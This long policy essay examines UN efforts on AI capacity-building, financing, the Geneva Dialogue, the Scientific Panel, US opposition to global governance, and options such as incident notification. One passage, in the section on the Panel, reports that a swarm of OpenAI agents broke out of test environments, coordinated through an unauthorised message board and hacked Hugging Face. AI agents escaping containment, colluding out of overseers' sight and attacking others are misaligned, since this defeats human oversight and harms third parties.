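UNESCO has the most developed programme, a readiness assessment that shows a government how prepared it is to apply UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics. The *Readiness assessment methodology* turns the Recommendation into indicators and divides the work between the agency and the country. A national team, usually with a local consultant, collects answers on law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and infrastructure, including whether the country has a data protection law and how many people are online. The team then consults officials, companies, universities and civil society groups, and writes a report with recommendations. By 2025 UNESCO counted around 70 countries at some stage of this process, though many had not yet published a report.

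The UN Development Programme (UNDP) has its own AI Landscape Assessment and AI Readiness Assessment, so two agencies offer governments similar assessments. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, mostly contributes research and policy advice. For example, it found that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

The ITU runs the AI Skills Coalition, an online platform that offers the general public AI courses at every level. Universities, governments, companies and other UN agencies supply the material. When the ITU launched the coalition in January 2025, it aimed to train 10,000 people in the first year.

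By July 2026 the UN had so many AI tools and programmes that its own staff struggled to find them. Richardson reports in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* that officials had mapped 508 tools across the system and found agencies duplicating one another's work. The UN AI Resource Hub, launched in Geneva on 7 July, is meant to give everyone a single entry point. The ITU also hosts a page listing the UN's AI training courses, mentoring schemes, research placements and fellowships.

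The newest programme is the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, the UN's version of the network that the Advisory Body proposed. Saudi Arabia and Kenya called for it at the General Assembly. By February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions for it, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. Four of the 14 (Ethiopia, Guinea, Rwanda and Senegal) are among the UN's least developed countries, while others, such as China and India, already have a lot to offer. By July, the number of countries was more than 20, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

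Nearly all these figures describe what the UN has done, which is different from what came of it.

| Programme | What the UN counts | What would show a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness assessments | Countries assessed and reports published | A law, budget or regulator that the government would not otherwise have created |
| AI Skills Coalition | 50 partners by mid-2025 | Learners who use the skills at work a year later, compared with similar people who did not take a course |
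| AI Resource Hub | 508 tools mapped | Officials who find a tool and use it, and duplicate projects that agencies close |
| Capacity-building network | More than 20 nominated centres | Training or computing time that reaches countries without a centre |

The second column is still useful because a course cannot help anyone if nobody attends. But an agency can raise every number in that column without achieving any of the results in the third.

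### From an assessment to a policy

Chile was the first country to complete UNESCO's assessment, and it probably offers the best example of an assessment that led to government action. UNESCO's recommendations included updating the national AI policy. In May 2024, a few months after the results came out, the government adopted an updated policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI according to risk.

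Chile might well have done this anyway. It had adopted its first AI policy in 2021, members of Congress had introduced an AI bill in April 2023, and the European Union was finishing its AI Act, which has the same risk-based structure. The assessment may have improved the policy or brought it forward, but the sequence of events cannot show by how much. A government that volunteers to go first is also likely to care about the subject already.

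Bangladesh is at an earlier stage. UNDP published its *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) in November of that year. Here too, the government had already done some work, publishing an AI strategy in 2020 and a draft AI policy in 2024. The draft allows a fairly good test of the assessment's effect, because comparing it with the policy Bangladesh finally adopts will show which of the assessment's recommendations appear only in the later text.

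Guterres reported a much more impressive result in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (July 2025). A German government agency trains officials in AI policy with a five-part course, and according to the report, more than 87 per cent of graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". Guterres took the figure as proof that this kind of help works.

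This figure is not persuasive. Guterres gave no source for it and did not say how many graduates there were. Individual officials do not implement national strategies, and if five people from one ministry took the course, a single strategy might count five times. Governments are also most likely to send officials on such a course when they are already writing a strategy. The programme is German, so even a sound result would be little evidence of how well the UN's own courses work.

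Guterres called the UN agencies' programmes "promising" but cited no evaluation of them, and none of the case studies he described has a comparison group. The UN could evaluate the programmes more rigorously without creating a new body, because UNESCO and UNDP have their own evaluation offices and the UN's Joint Inspection Unit can review several agencies at once.

But this would be hard to do well for whole countries. Suppose UNESCO assessed 40 countries and left 40 similar ones for later, and within two years half of the first group and 30 per cent of the second adopted an AI strategy. With so few countries, even a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 15, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Adopting a strategy also doesn't guarantee action. According to Guterres, many countries that have one still lack a clear plan for carrying it out.

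Courses are easier to test because they involve more people. If a fellowship had 2,000 qualified applicants and 500 places, the organisers could draw lots for the places and, a year later, ask all 2,000 what they were doing. This would cost little compared with the fellowship itself.

### The Global Fund for AI

The Advisory Body proposed the Global Fund for AI in September 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide". The fund would collect public and private donations and spend them in countries with few resources for AI, according to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*. This is a more modest aim than closing the divide, because each country would get enough to start using and adapting AI even if the leaders remained far ahead.

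In the Global Digital Compact, member states asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" but did not create the Fund. He responded with his 2025 report, which sorts countries into five tiers.

| Tier | What a country has | Where its money is likely to come from |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Usually no AI strategy, unreliable power and internet, hardly any specialists | Its own budget, aid and philanthropy |
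| 1: AI experimenters | Often a strategy, basic computing in universities or government, first pilots | The same, since private loans are very hard to get |
| 2: AI ready | A national data centre or computing cluster, new AI companies | Development banks, philanthropy and some private partners |
| 3: AI-enabled | AI in wide use, stable power, strong universities | A similar mix, with more private money |
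| 4: AI developers | Large models of its own and the computing to train them | Mostly private investors |

The Fund would concentrate on tier 0. Guterres wanted every country there to reach a "minimum irreducible capacity" of skills, compute, data and models, with a national strategy and some international cooperation. A country with that capacity could try AI in a few public services and write sensible rules for it, but would still be very far from building a frontier model.

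He estimated that $1 billion to $3 billion could bring a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years, but did not say how many countries. He expected most of them to come from the 92 least developed, landlocked and small island states. If the Fund divided $3 billion equally among all 92 over four years, each would get about $8 million a year. That might pay for a small AI centre, a few dozen specialists and some rented computing, but it would not cover a large data centre and its power supply.

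Guterres's most original idea for raising the money was for big technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would require $6 trillion in transactions at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower one. He also suggested bonds that donors would repay over time, and debt relief for countries that spend the savings on AI.

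Guterres's precedents are less encouraging than he made them sound, because the best of them depend on legally required payments. The airline ticket charge he cited has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, but in France, the main source of the money, it is a tax passengers cannot refuse. Bonds allowed Gavi, the vaccine alliance, to spend early because donor governments had made legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. Guterres had been asked for voluntary options, and companies may respond to those as they have to the Cali Fund, which is nearly empty.

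In New Delhi in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion, the top of his earlier range. In a speech published by the United Nations, he called it less than one per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. The five big American technology companies are likely to invest more than that every day and a half in 2026. In July he said he would "soon" present recommendations for the Fund.

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Officials had said beforehand that they expected pledges, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The summit's closing document urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global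 Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still described the Fund as something Guterres "has proposed". More than two years after the Advisory Body suggested it, the Fund did not exist and so had funded nothing, and Guterres's successor will have to decide whether to keep asking for it.

The UN's own record of progress gives a more positive impression. *Objective 5.9*, a UN page that tracks what states promised on AI financing in the Compact, lists a report from Guterres as the only milestone and marks it "Completed".

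If the Fund opens, Guterres wants independent evaluations while projects are running, open data, and a yearly public report on changes in AI use and their effects on development. This is much better than counting courses. He also suggested paying some grants only when a country reaches agreed targets, which could work badly if the targets are wrong. His examples of targets for debt relief included training a set number of AI professionals and writing a national strategy by a deadline. A ministry short of money could meet both by running a quick course and hiring a consultant.

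Other donors might fill the gap. At a summit in Kigali in 2025, African governments and their partners agreed to set up a $60 billion AI fund for the continent, 20 times the UN's target. But Guterres warned that several such announcements had no clear source of money. Even if the fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing from the recent announcements. This is probably the best argument for a UN fund, since the UN has staff in countries that other donors overlook.

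### What has worked elsewhere

The best recent evidence that AI can help people in a poor country comes from a company, Google DeepMind. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which pupils used an AI tutor, based on Google's Gemini model, in lessons led by their teachers. After eight weeks, maths scores were 0.26 standard deviations higher with the tutor than without it, which is more than pupils there typically gain in a year. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 60 per cent of it.

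This is a large effect for an eight-week trial. But Google had an interest in a good result, and a trial this short cannot show whether the gain lasts. The stronger students gained most, so a programme meant to narrow the gap between Sierra Leone and richer countries could widen the gap between children in the same classroom.

A health example from India is larger but harder to interpret. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and people often notice nothing until they start to go blind. AI software can spot the damage in a photograph. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, such software has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India and saved thousands from preventable blindness. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of those thousands would have kept their sight anyway, because a nurse or doctor would have caught some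 of the damage in the same photographs.

The Indian software worked alongside an existing network of clinics that made sure patients got treatment. Screening would not have saved their sight if the nearest eye surgeon had been 300 kilometres away. A similar system had done very well in the laboratory, but when Google researchers studied it in Thai clinics, in work published in 2020, it rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to assess, often because nurses had taken them in badly darkened rooms. Slow internet connections also delayed screening.

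These cases are better evidence for AI in schools and clinics than for readiness assessments or online courses, but they do suggest where a UN programme could help. In both Sierra Leone and India, the tool depended on people who already had a use for it in their work, and many such people have had no training. The Panel found that around a third of teachers were using AI in 2024, and that those who weren't most often cited a lack of knowledge and skills. If a teacher has a tablet but doesn't know what to do with it, a good course may be what they still need.

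### Training without compute, power or jobs

Critics of capacity-building often object that training is the cheap part and achieves little where there are no computers, electricity or work. Guterres partly agreed, describing skills, compute, data and strategy as interdependent and saying that tier 0 countries lack most of them.

How much access to computing power matters depends on the kind of training. An engineer who learns to adapt a language model will forget most of what she learned without many hours on powerful chips, whereas an official who learns to write a contract for AI software needs only a laptop. The Panel's November 2026 brief on capacity-building, which UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises, treats computing power as one requirement alongside expertise, data, institutions and the ability to test a system.

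The Panel also thinks countries can adapt a language model at modest cost with an open model, rented compute and good local data, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The Panel found that data is the most reusable thing a country can pay for, but attracts the least investment. If that is right, donors who want a visible project may be wrong to fund computing hardware instead of data. A collection of well-labelled Hausa speech would be useful to developers for many years, while chips start to become outdated as soon as they are in use.

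The owner of rented compute can cut it off, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June 2026. Sharing could help, and participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of chips that would guarantee every country a basic level of computing power. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) favours similar coalitions, citing Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. It expresses doubt that anything the UN does can counter American and Chinese dominance, so a pool should be judged by whether a university in Lusaka gets computing time it could not otherwise afford.

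A pool of chips can't make up for a lack of electricity. A clinic with power for four hours a day has more urgent uses for that power than AI, so a donor who wants AI to help the clinic should probably buy solar panels first.

The objection about jobs has good evidence behind it, though from older kinds of training. In 2017 the economist David McKenzie reviewed experiments with vocational courses in developing countries. For every 100 people offered a place, fewer than three found a job they would not have found anyway. AI courses could do better if employers want the skills badly enough, but that is a reason to measure their results rather than assume them. The skills worth teaching also change quickly. In 2025 Guterres recommended coding boot camps, among other things. Now that AI writes most of the new code at AI companies, a beginner's programming course may lead to fewer jobs than its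 organisers expect.

Some capacity is useful even if it creates few jobs. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to figures the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, gave before Bridgetown. There are about 25 low-income countries, so most of them have no team to deal with a breach like the one in Australia. A team of ten people could greatly limit the damage from such a breach.

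Testing models in local languages, where safeguards tend to be weaker, also requires mostly people and time. The Panel wants native speakers to help write the tests, which foreign developers cannot easily do alone. It estimates that over 1,000 of the world's 7,000 or so languages already have the foundations for inclusion in AI systems. The tests would also give governments evidence to show a developer whose model fails, which most governments now lack.

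### Trained people who leave

A good AI engineer in Kampala can earn many times her salary by moving to London or San Francisco. If she leaves, Uganda has paid for her education, but Britain or the United States gets most of the benefit. The Panel treats keeping talent as a part of AI capacity separate from training it.

Research on migration gives some reason to be less gloomy. The prospect of a well-paid job abroad encourages more people to study, and not all of them leave. In *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream* (2017), Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales found that American work visas led more Indians to train in computer science. Those who never got a visa, and those who came home when theirs ran out, helped India's software industry grow.

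India had large engineering colleges and a domestic industry that could employ the people who stayed. In a country with 30 AI specialists, losing the five best may close the only research group and leave nobody to teach the next students. The prospect of emigration also cannot raise the number of graduates much if the university has no places for them. So emigration is a weak objection to capacity-building in a country like India and a fairly strong one in many of the countries the Global Fund is supposed to help first. Engineers also no longer have to emigrate to work for a foreign company. An engineer who works remotely from Kampala would pay taxes and spend her salary in Uganda, but the health ministry still couldn't hire her.

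Guterres suggested incentives for graduates to stay in their home countries and ways for emigrants to teach there. The Panel mentions regional residencies and doctorates that students split between a leading university and a partner nearer home. These schemes keep people in touch with a research group without making them choose permanently between home and abroad.

Training people who are unlikely to leave may be a simpler answer. Nurses emigrate in large numbers, but 45-year-old district officials and primary school teachers usually don't, and a short course on using an AI tool well adds little to what they could earn abroad. The Sierra Leone trial relied on teachers like these. A fund with about $8 million a year for each country could train a great many of them. Choosing by lot which schools went first would make it possible to tell within a year or two whether the money had done any good.

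## Whether a universal forum can act in time

Rules for frontier AI might be out of date if they take a year or two to agree, and critics of the UN doubt that 193 governments can agree on anything soon enough to matter. Annalena Baerbock, President of the General Assembly until September 2026, told a summit in Geneva in July that agreement among all the members was "almost impossible", Tech Policy Press reports. The UN's record since September 2024 suggests that she was right about rules, though the UN has produced evidence much more quickly.

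### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

CADE counted more than 3,000 participants at the first Global Dialogue, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and people from more than 1,000 organisations. At an event reported by the Global Network Initiative, Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, put the figures lower, at over 100 countries and 2,200 participants. He spoke before the co-chairs published their summary, so he may have used an early count. He also acknowledged complaints that the organisers could not accommodate every member state.

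The United States took part only at the working level. According to Brookings, it sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The European Union's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, according to a United Nations transcript. He also proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. Delegates negotiated none of these proposals, because the Dialogue cannot make rules.

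In their summary, which the UN Innovation Network describes, the co-chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI could do a lot for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Countries still differ widely in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills, and closing these gaps will take sustained investment.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
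- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

No delegation seems likely to object to any of these. None concerns frontier systems in particular, although safety had its own session. The co-chairs recorded disagreements over scope, priorities and institutions, which cover most of what a negotiator would have to settle.

Participants in the Brookings discussion disagreed about what the Dialogue had achieved. Some saw the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found the talk abstract. Both reactions seem fair for a first meeting with no power to decide anything. But the Dialogue's present mandate covers only one more meeting, so it has little time to become more specific.

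### How far AI moves between meetings

The Advisory Body published its report in September 2024, and governments plan to review the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, 36 months later. In the study that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. If it doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) over any *m*-month interval in the UN's process, including these 36 months.

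| Interval | Months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach to the Panel's brief on it | About 2 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Geneva Dialogue to New York Dialogue | 10 | 2.7 times | 5.7 times |
| Compact to the resolution creating the Panel and the Dialogue | 11 | 3 times | 6.7 times |
| Advisory Body's report to Geneva Dialogue | 22 | 9 times | 45 times |
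| Advisory Body's report to review of the Compact | 36 | 35 times | 512 times |

If an agent could do a one-hour task in September 2024, its successors could do about a week's work by September 2027 at the slower rate, or about three months' work at the faster one.

This calculation assumes the trend holds for the whole period, including nine months still to come. The result also depends heavily on the review date. If governments held it in May 2027, as Brookings expects, the range would be 24 to 256 times. If they waited until August 2028, the latest date Oweke thought possible, it would be about 105 to 3,400 times.

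The study measured certain software tasks, and studies of this kind usually count a task as within a system's ability if the system succeeds about half the time. An agent that can work 35 times as long is not 35 times as dangerous, and it may still fail at jobs that need judgement or physical work. The calculation is better evidence that an old safety test will miss new abilities than that the world has become less safe by a particular amount.

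Some rules also go out of date faster than others. A rule requiring a licence for every model above a fixed size may cover the wrong models within a year, but developers' duty to tell other countries about a break-in would still make sense after AI had advanced much further. A slow forum should therefore avoid writing numbers into its agreements, or let a technical body change them.

The UN is slow, but so are other institutions. The EU can pass binding laws, but it has just postponed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. The network of AI safety institutes is small, but it still took 20 months to finish its first guidance. In an emergency, a developer or its home government would act faster than any of these bodies. In June 2026, for example, the US government got Anthropic's models switched off worldwide in one evening.

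### Can governments trust the Panel?

The Scientific Panel has been the fastest part of the UN's process. Its members first met in March 2026, held more than 60 online meetings and a three-day plenary, and published a preliminary report with 386 references on 1 July. Their first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

They also reacted quickly to the July breach of Hugging Face, publishing a brief on it by the time the General Assembly's leaders met in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The brief described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. Two months is quick for a scientific body, but much too slow for anyone trying to stop an attack.

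Working quickly may have made the Panel less accurate. In its July report, the Panel said that 118 countries "are not engaged" in major AI governance discussions, but that was the Advisory Body's figure from May 2024 and was already out of date.

Two days after the Panel presented its report in Geneva, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the Panel's independence.

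The Panel relies on donors, which could create conflicts of interest. Its report lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund set up by the founder of eBay. No AI company is listed, and neither is the American or Chinese government. That rules out the most obvious conflicts, but a government that wants to discredit a finding could still complain that three American allies paid for it. Regular funding from the UN's budget would address this better than finding more donors.

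The Panel's reliance on UN staff is another concern. The UN's digital office coordinates the secretariat, and officials from agencies with their own AI programmes, including ITU and UNESCO, served as rapporteurs. The UN's answer is that, under the Panel's rules, members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the three people who helped with drafting answer to the Panel on content, although the UN's university employs them.

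These are sensible protections against direct interference, but they do less to address a shared outlook. The Panel "proceeds from the premise" that the UN is the foremost forum for cross-border risks of this scale, which is a political opinion rather than a scientific finding. It also says the Global Fund for AI "may help", though Guterres, who chose the Panel's members, proposed the Fund. Neither remark affects the Panel's findings about AI agents, but a reader in Washington who already distrusts the UN will notice both.

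The co-chairs understand this problem and, as Brookings reports, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. They could easily do more. Members must disclose conflicts of interest to the UN, but the report gives only their names and countries, not their employers or funding. Medical journals routinely print such details with a paper, and the Panel could do the same in 2027.

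### The American refusal

The United States has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI. At the UN in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, and CSIS notes that no other country took that position. In New Delhi the following February, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that bureaucracy and central control would prevent people from benefiting from AI.

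Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said the Department of Justice would watch the technology. His government's main policy on new models is voluntary. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release, and the order states that it does not impose a compulsory licence.

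Kratsios was more specific at the Security Council on 23 September, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Some people at the UN hope for that. The Advisory Body named conditions for an agency with inspectors, Guterres wants common standards for frontier systems, and governments may use the review of the Compact to open talks on a legal instrument. A government that opposes all of this has some reason to object early.

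Washington's treatment of Anthropic's foreign customers in June makes it harder to believe that the US objects to control as such. That September, it also agreed to set up a channel with China for AI incidents. It seems willing to accept arrangements it can leave or dominate, but not ones in which other countries could outvote it.

China, unlike the United States, is not opposed to oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China risks little by taking this position while American opposition makes such oversight unlikely, so nobody will know how much inspection China would accept until the United States agrees to some.

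### What other countries could do without Washington

Without the United States, the other 192 members could not set limits on most frontier training. They could still set conditions on how companies use and sell AI in their own countries, and American developers want those customers. Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy head, thinks binding global frameworks are out of reach in the present climate, which leaves national rules that companies apply everywhere. The EU is probably big enough to influence companies this way, but Malawi is not. Common rules negotiated at the UN would let small countries ask for the same thing at the same time.

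Technical standards are another route. ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models in March 2025, and a state-backed Chinese academy is leading an effort to build shared tests. If American officials stay away from this work, Chinese engineers will have more influence over what counts as a safe model. That prospect may eventually do more than appeals to cooperation to bring the United States back.

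Emmanuel Macron suggested a more expensive alternative. Jeong Seung-pil (2026) of the South Korean news site iNews24 reports that the French president asked countries to pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model, so that no country becomes a vassal of a great power. The model could give participating countries something to fall back on if Washington cut them off again. However, it would not slow anyone down and might add another competitor to the race.

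All these plans assume that the remaining countries agree with one another. On 25 November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI for development. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions. The Assembly had created the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus 15 months earlier.

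Countries' votes reflected more than their support for or opposition to the UN. The draft probably lost some votes because Russia sponsored it. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure, and the EU thought the draft would influence another UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions there had begun. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue.

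Governments could not agree even on a text about the UN's power to convene them, although that power was one of the four points of convergence in Geneva. That is a bad sign for the co-chairs of the New York meeting, who must get governments to agree on "common understandings".

### Two powers draft the limits and everyone reviews them

The leading states could write the first draft and other states could amend it before it becomes general law, which is one way to combine the two approaches. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons was made roughly this way. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a committee of 18 countries in August 1967. Other governments then obtained a stronger right to peaceful nuclear technology, a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament, and a 25-year term instead of an unlimited one. The General Assembly endorsed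 the text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and the treaty took effect in March 1970.

The United States and China might agree not to release any AI model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and might agree on how to test for this. They would follow the rule immediately. A UN conference would then review it, and other states could ask for tests in more languages, help enforcing the rule at home, or an expiry date.

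Outsiders would gain the chance to change the terms and refuse to renew them. They would also be safer from the day the two powers began to comply, whatever happened at the conference. The two powers would control the first draft and would not have to wait for 191 other governments. The two powers might accept the later review because they will need those governments once similar abilities appear in cheap models that people can run anywhere.

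The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took 31 months to go from draft to entry into force. Over the same period, the length of tasks AI agents can complete would grow at least twentyfold, so an AI agreement would need a quick way to update its technical limits. Under the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, a two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every party without new ratification. The United States would not accept being outvoted on frontier AI, but it might accept a rule that also required American and Chinese consent for any change.

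The Security Council offers a faster but less inclusive route. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked it to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Seven months later it unanimously required every UN member to pass laws keeping such weapons from terrorists. The Council could do something similar for AI if its five permanent members agreed, and France has argued that dangerous cyber, biological and chemical knowledge brings AI within the Council's remit. But the Council has only 15 members, so most countries would have to obey a rule they had no vote on. Supporters of the inclusion-first view would have good reason to object to that process, even if they liked the rule.

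### Access in return for safeguards

Under the nuclear treaty, states without nuclear weapons also agree to forgo them and accept inspections in exchange for help with peaceful technology, a bargain that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) oversees. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty probably helped keep the number down, though it was not the only reason. According to Jeong, Guterres said in September 2026 that Cold War rivals had accepted the need to manage a shared existential danger and that AI called for the same.

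Under an AI version, a country might require its data centres to know who their largest customers are, act against people who strip the safeguards from dangerous models, and report serious incidents. In return it would get computing power, help with testing and reliable access to strong models. Camelli and de Mooij proposed something close to this for the UN. Their plan has two frameworks, one for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds, and one for capacity and access. They wanted governments to deliver both over the first two Dialogues, and the first has now passed without either.

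Outsiders would gain most from reliable access, since a promise of access means little if the supplier's government can cancel it overnight. To address a similar problem, the IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan that a member can buy if politics cuts off its normal supply. A neutral data centre could likewise hold a capable model for members to use in an emergency. Developers would fear theft, so the model would probably be a generation behind the frontier, but it would still be good enough for most hospitals and tax offices.

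The United States might accept a guarantee of access for commercial reasons. Many of its partners in Pax Silica already want reassurance about access to American models, and a guarantee would make those models easier to sell against Chinese ones that anyone can download. China would find it hard to object to the principle because it already presents itself as a dependable supplier to poorer countries. Both countries would also get more help against misuse abroad.

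Nuclear inspections mostly take place in countries without nuclear weapons, while the nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. The danger from frontier AI, however, begins in American and Chinese laboratories, so a treaty that let inspectors into Rwanda's data centres but not OpenAI's would not protect anyone from OpenAI's mistakes. Rwanda would benefit from signing only if the leading states also accepted some inspection, or if what it received in return was valuable enough in itself.

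Developing countries remember that the nuclear powers promised more than fifty years ago to negotiate disarmament and still have their weapons. They would be wise to ask for benefits that arrive when their own obligations begin, such as chips installed on their territory, rather than accept promises of later ones.

### Warning every country about incidents

Sharing news of incidents is the least ambitious of these ideas and probably the easiest to agree on. Parts of it already exist. California requires developers to report incidents in four categories of risk, and it has worked with New York on a common definition. The OECD tracks AI incidents and has offered its data to the Global Dialogue. The United States and China have agreed on their own channel, but as of mid-November they had not publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China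 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

None of this would have given Australia a right to hear promptly about the agent in its Medicare portal. Under a universal system, a developer would have to report a serious incident to its own government within a fixed time. The government would then send a short notice to a contact in each affected country, or to every country if it could not tell which were affected. Details that could help an attacker would go only to the people fixing the problem.

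The notices would have to go out quickly. A Microsoft executive told the Security Council in November that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered security weakness into a working attack, according to EconoTimes. A yearly meeting is too slow to respond to such an attack, but it could settle in advance whom to call and what counts as serious. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly argues for regular talks between the United States and China before a crisis.

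A duty to warn would give outsiders time to protect themselves. The leading states would give up very little, since the duty would not limit what their companies can build, and they would receive warnings in return. The United States has already accepted the idea in dealing with its main rival. Companies may resist because a report can lead to lawsuits and bad publicity, so governments might have to keep some reports confidential.

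Governments have also acted quickly in the past. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Swedish monitors detected the radiation before the Soviet Union told anyone abroad. Governments negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents through the IAEA and adopted it that September, and it took effect in October, six months after the explosion. Governments moved that quickly because the duty was simple and a disaster had just shown why they needed it. For AI, they could start before a disaster by agreeing in New York in May 2027 on a list of contacts in every member state, which needs no treaty and costs almost nothing.
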